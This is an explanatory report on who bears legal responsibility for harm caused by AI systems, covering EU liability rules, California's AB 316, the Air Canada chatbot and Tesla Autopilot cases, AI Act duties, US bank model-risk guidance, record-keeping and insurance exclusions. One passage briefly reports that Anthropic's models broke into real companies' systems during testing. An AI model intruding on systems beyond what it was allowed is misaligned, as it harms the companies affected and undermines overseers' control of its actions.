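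According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand becomes liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. This exclusion affects many uses of AI agents. JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

A family whose claim is refused can still sue the insurer under the contract for the money it owes them. People without a contract have a harder task. For example, a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may have to prove discrimination or negligence under national law, without the directive's help on evidence.

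In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament clashed over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. However, the AI Act mainly sets duties that authorities enforce, and fines for breaching them do not compensate victims.

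*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is released. Anthropic was running tests when its models broke into real companies' systems, and the new directive applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

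### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a simple guardrail that will still work as the technology changes.

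AB 316 does not make companies liable without fault. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim still has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

The responsibility gap could therefore return in another form. An insurer in California could not argue that its assistant had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen a bias against handwriting. The law does not settle whether the insurer's choices were good enough, so a court would have to judge them by what the insurer tested, what it knew and what a careful insurer would have checked.

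### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small Canadian case shows that responsibility can be easy to settle when a company's own system misinforms a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

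The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

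The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, because Air Canada could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts.

The tribunal never had to establish how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave it no information on that. The wrong answer could have come from a trained model or from an outdated script. The customer had a screenshot of the promise, so the cause made no difference to him. Air Canada would have needed to know the cause to prevent the same mistake or recover the money from a supplier.

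### Benavides v. Tesla

In a much larger American case, a jury divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver of one of its cars. This account follows the Chinese technology news site Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026). On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver assistance on. McGee bent down to pick up a phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

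Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot had been on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The verdict is under appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive punitive damages hold back innovations that benefit society. If the limit applied to the $43 million, Tesla would owe about $172 million instead of $243 million.

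If the verdict stands, it will be an important counterexample to the moral crumple zone. The jury put most of the fault on an inattentive driver but assigned 33% to the maker. The criminal case after the Uber crash could not divide fault by percentage, as a civil jury can, because a prosecutor must show that each accused person committed a crime. One verdict is weak evidence of what other juries will do, and the 33% is a judgement that nobody can check by measurement.

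### Duties of providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Courts usually act after someone is harmed. Regulators can assign responsibility earlier by telling each company what it must do before and during a system's use. The EU AI Act does this for systems it classifies as high-risk.

*Article 16* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, keep documentation and have the system assessed before it goes on the market. The provider must also correct a system that does not comply.

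The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, which concern how the system is used. The deployer must assign competent overseers, follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. For the listed high-risk uses, it must also tell people that it is using an AI system to help make decisions about them.

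Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider in law if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. An insurer that retrained a high-risk system on its own files could therefore take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

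### What replaced the US bank guidance

Banks have managed the risk of mathematical models for much longer. From 2011, the main US guidance was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", a critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. It also recommends clear roles, an inventory of models and continued monitoring. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but it should still validate the model and check its results.

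SR 26-2, guidance for banks, excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to decide for themselves what controls such systems need. The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US bank guidance, SR 26-2 |
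|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Provider and deployer, each with its own | The bank, even for a model it bought |
| Legal force | Binding | Not binding |
| Language models | Covered if the use is high-risk | Excluded |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | April 2026 |
| Main check | Assessment before sale, then monitoring | Independent challenge throughout the model's life |

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, which makes sense when the provider knows the model and the deployer knows the customers. But each may assume the other has tested for faults such as the bias against handwriting. The bank guidance avoids this by leaving the bank responsible for all the work, though a bank may be unable to examine a model if the provider keeps the details secret.

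Neither set of rules clearly covers the claims assistant, because its work may not be on the Act's high-risk list and the insurer is not a bank. The insurer could still borrow from both by stating in its contract which tests each company will run and by giving one independent expert the power to delay an update.

The insurer also needs to divide responsibility among its own staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four roles set out in the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the insurer, a board committee could oversee the risk, the head of claims could own it, a risk team could monitor it, and internal auditors could check that the others did their work. The code also requires providers to give these people enough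 staff, money, information and computing power. A head of claims who owned the risk but could not pay for more reviewers would be blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

### Records for one wrong refusal

When the family asks what happened in March, the insurer can answer only from what it recorded at the time. It would need at least these records:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which system made the decision? | Versions of the model, its instructions, its settings and the scanning program |
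| What did the assistant receive and produce? | The papers as scanned, the policy text it looked up, its decision and its stated reason |
| Who was responsible for the assistant? | The name of the executive who owned the risk and could switch it off |
| What risk had the insurer accepted? | The safety case, its limits and known doubts, and the signature and date of approval |
| Who upheld the refusal, and under what conditions? | The reviewer's name, authority and training, the time spent, the number of files that day and what the screen showed |
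| Could the insurer have known earlier? | Audit results, complaints, alarms and what staff did about them |
| Who else did the fault affect? | A searchable list of refusals with handwritten invoices |

The conditions a reviewer worked under are the easiest details to leave out of a log. A log that records only "upheld by reviewer 7" makes that reviewer look like the cause. If it also records that the reviewer had to check 90 files an hour on a screen that didn't show the original invoice, the manager who set the pace and the designer of the screen can be held accountable too.

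A company needs more than an organisational chart to show who was in charge. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, recommends evidence of the named reviewer, the authority to decide, the event that should trigger intervention and the route for escalating problems. It also wants companies to prove that their retention policy covers the AI system and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

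Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. The family might learn only after a year that the refusal was wrong, perhaps from a news report about similar cases. Under the Product Liability Directive, victims have three years to sue after they become aware of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Contract claims can also be brought years later. Keeping logs for longer increases the risk to customers' privacy, so the insurer might keep full records of refusals for longer than those of small approvals.

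Even complete records will not show why the assistant refused the claim, because the reason it gave may not be the real one. An engineer could still test whether handwriting made the difference by resubmitting the claim with typed and handwritten invoices, but only if the old version of the assistant and its settings still exist.

Managers may hesitate to write down their doubts, because a lawyer could later use the document to show that they knew of the danger. The directive's disclosure rules weaken this incentive to leave doubts unrecorded for physical products, since a court can presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. The directive puts no such pressure on an insurer that refuses a claim, so a regulator or the insurer's own board would have to demand the records.

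### Liability insurers and AI exclusions

The claims insurer itself buys insurance to cover what it may owe others. Some companies that sell this cover have moved to exclude AI. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI tools. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for the US industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

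Insurers may exclude AI because they find the risk hard to price, not necessarily because they consider it especially dangerous. They cover young drivers and houses in storm areas because they have records from which to calculate a price. They have few records of AI losses, and old records may be of little use in predicting losses from next year's models.

Liability insurers also have to consider whether many customers could suffer a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss from AI. It should expect to pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the companies use the same model and one fault affects them all, it may pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the second pattern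 could bankrupt the insurer. Since models tend to share errors and many companies use the same few models, insurers have good reason to worry about this.

Insurers may also want to remove AI from general policies so that they can sell cover for it separately, as they did with cyberattacks. An optional exclusion gives them something to bargain with, too. The filings are therefore evidence that some insurers want to control their exposure, but not an estimate of the risk.

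Other insurers have started to sell the missing cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through underwriters at Lloyd's of London that can pay for losses when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Comparing performance with that assessment lets both sides measure part of the uncertainty. For the claims assistant, such a policy might cover a rise in wrong refusals from 1% to 3%, but it would offer little protection against the 1% the insurer already knew about.

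Gaps in insurance weaken accountability, because a small provider without cover may be unable to pay the damages a court orders. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows member countries to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims of defective products who get nothing because the liable company is insolvent. The European Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on whether companies can obtain product liability insurance.
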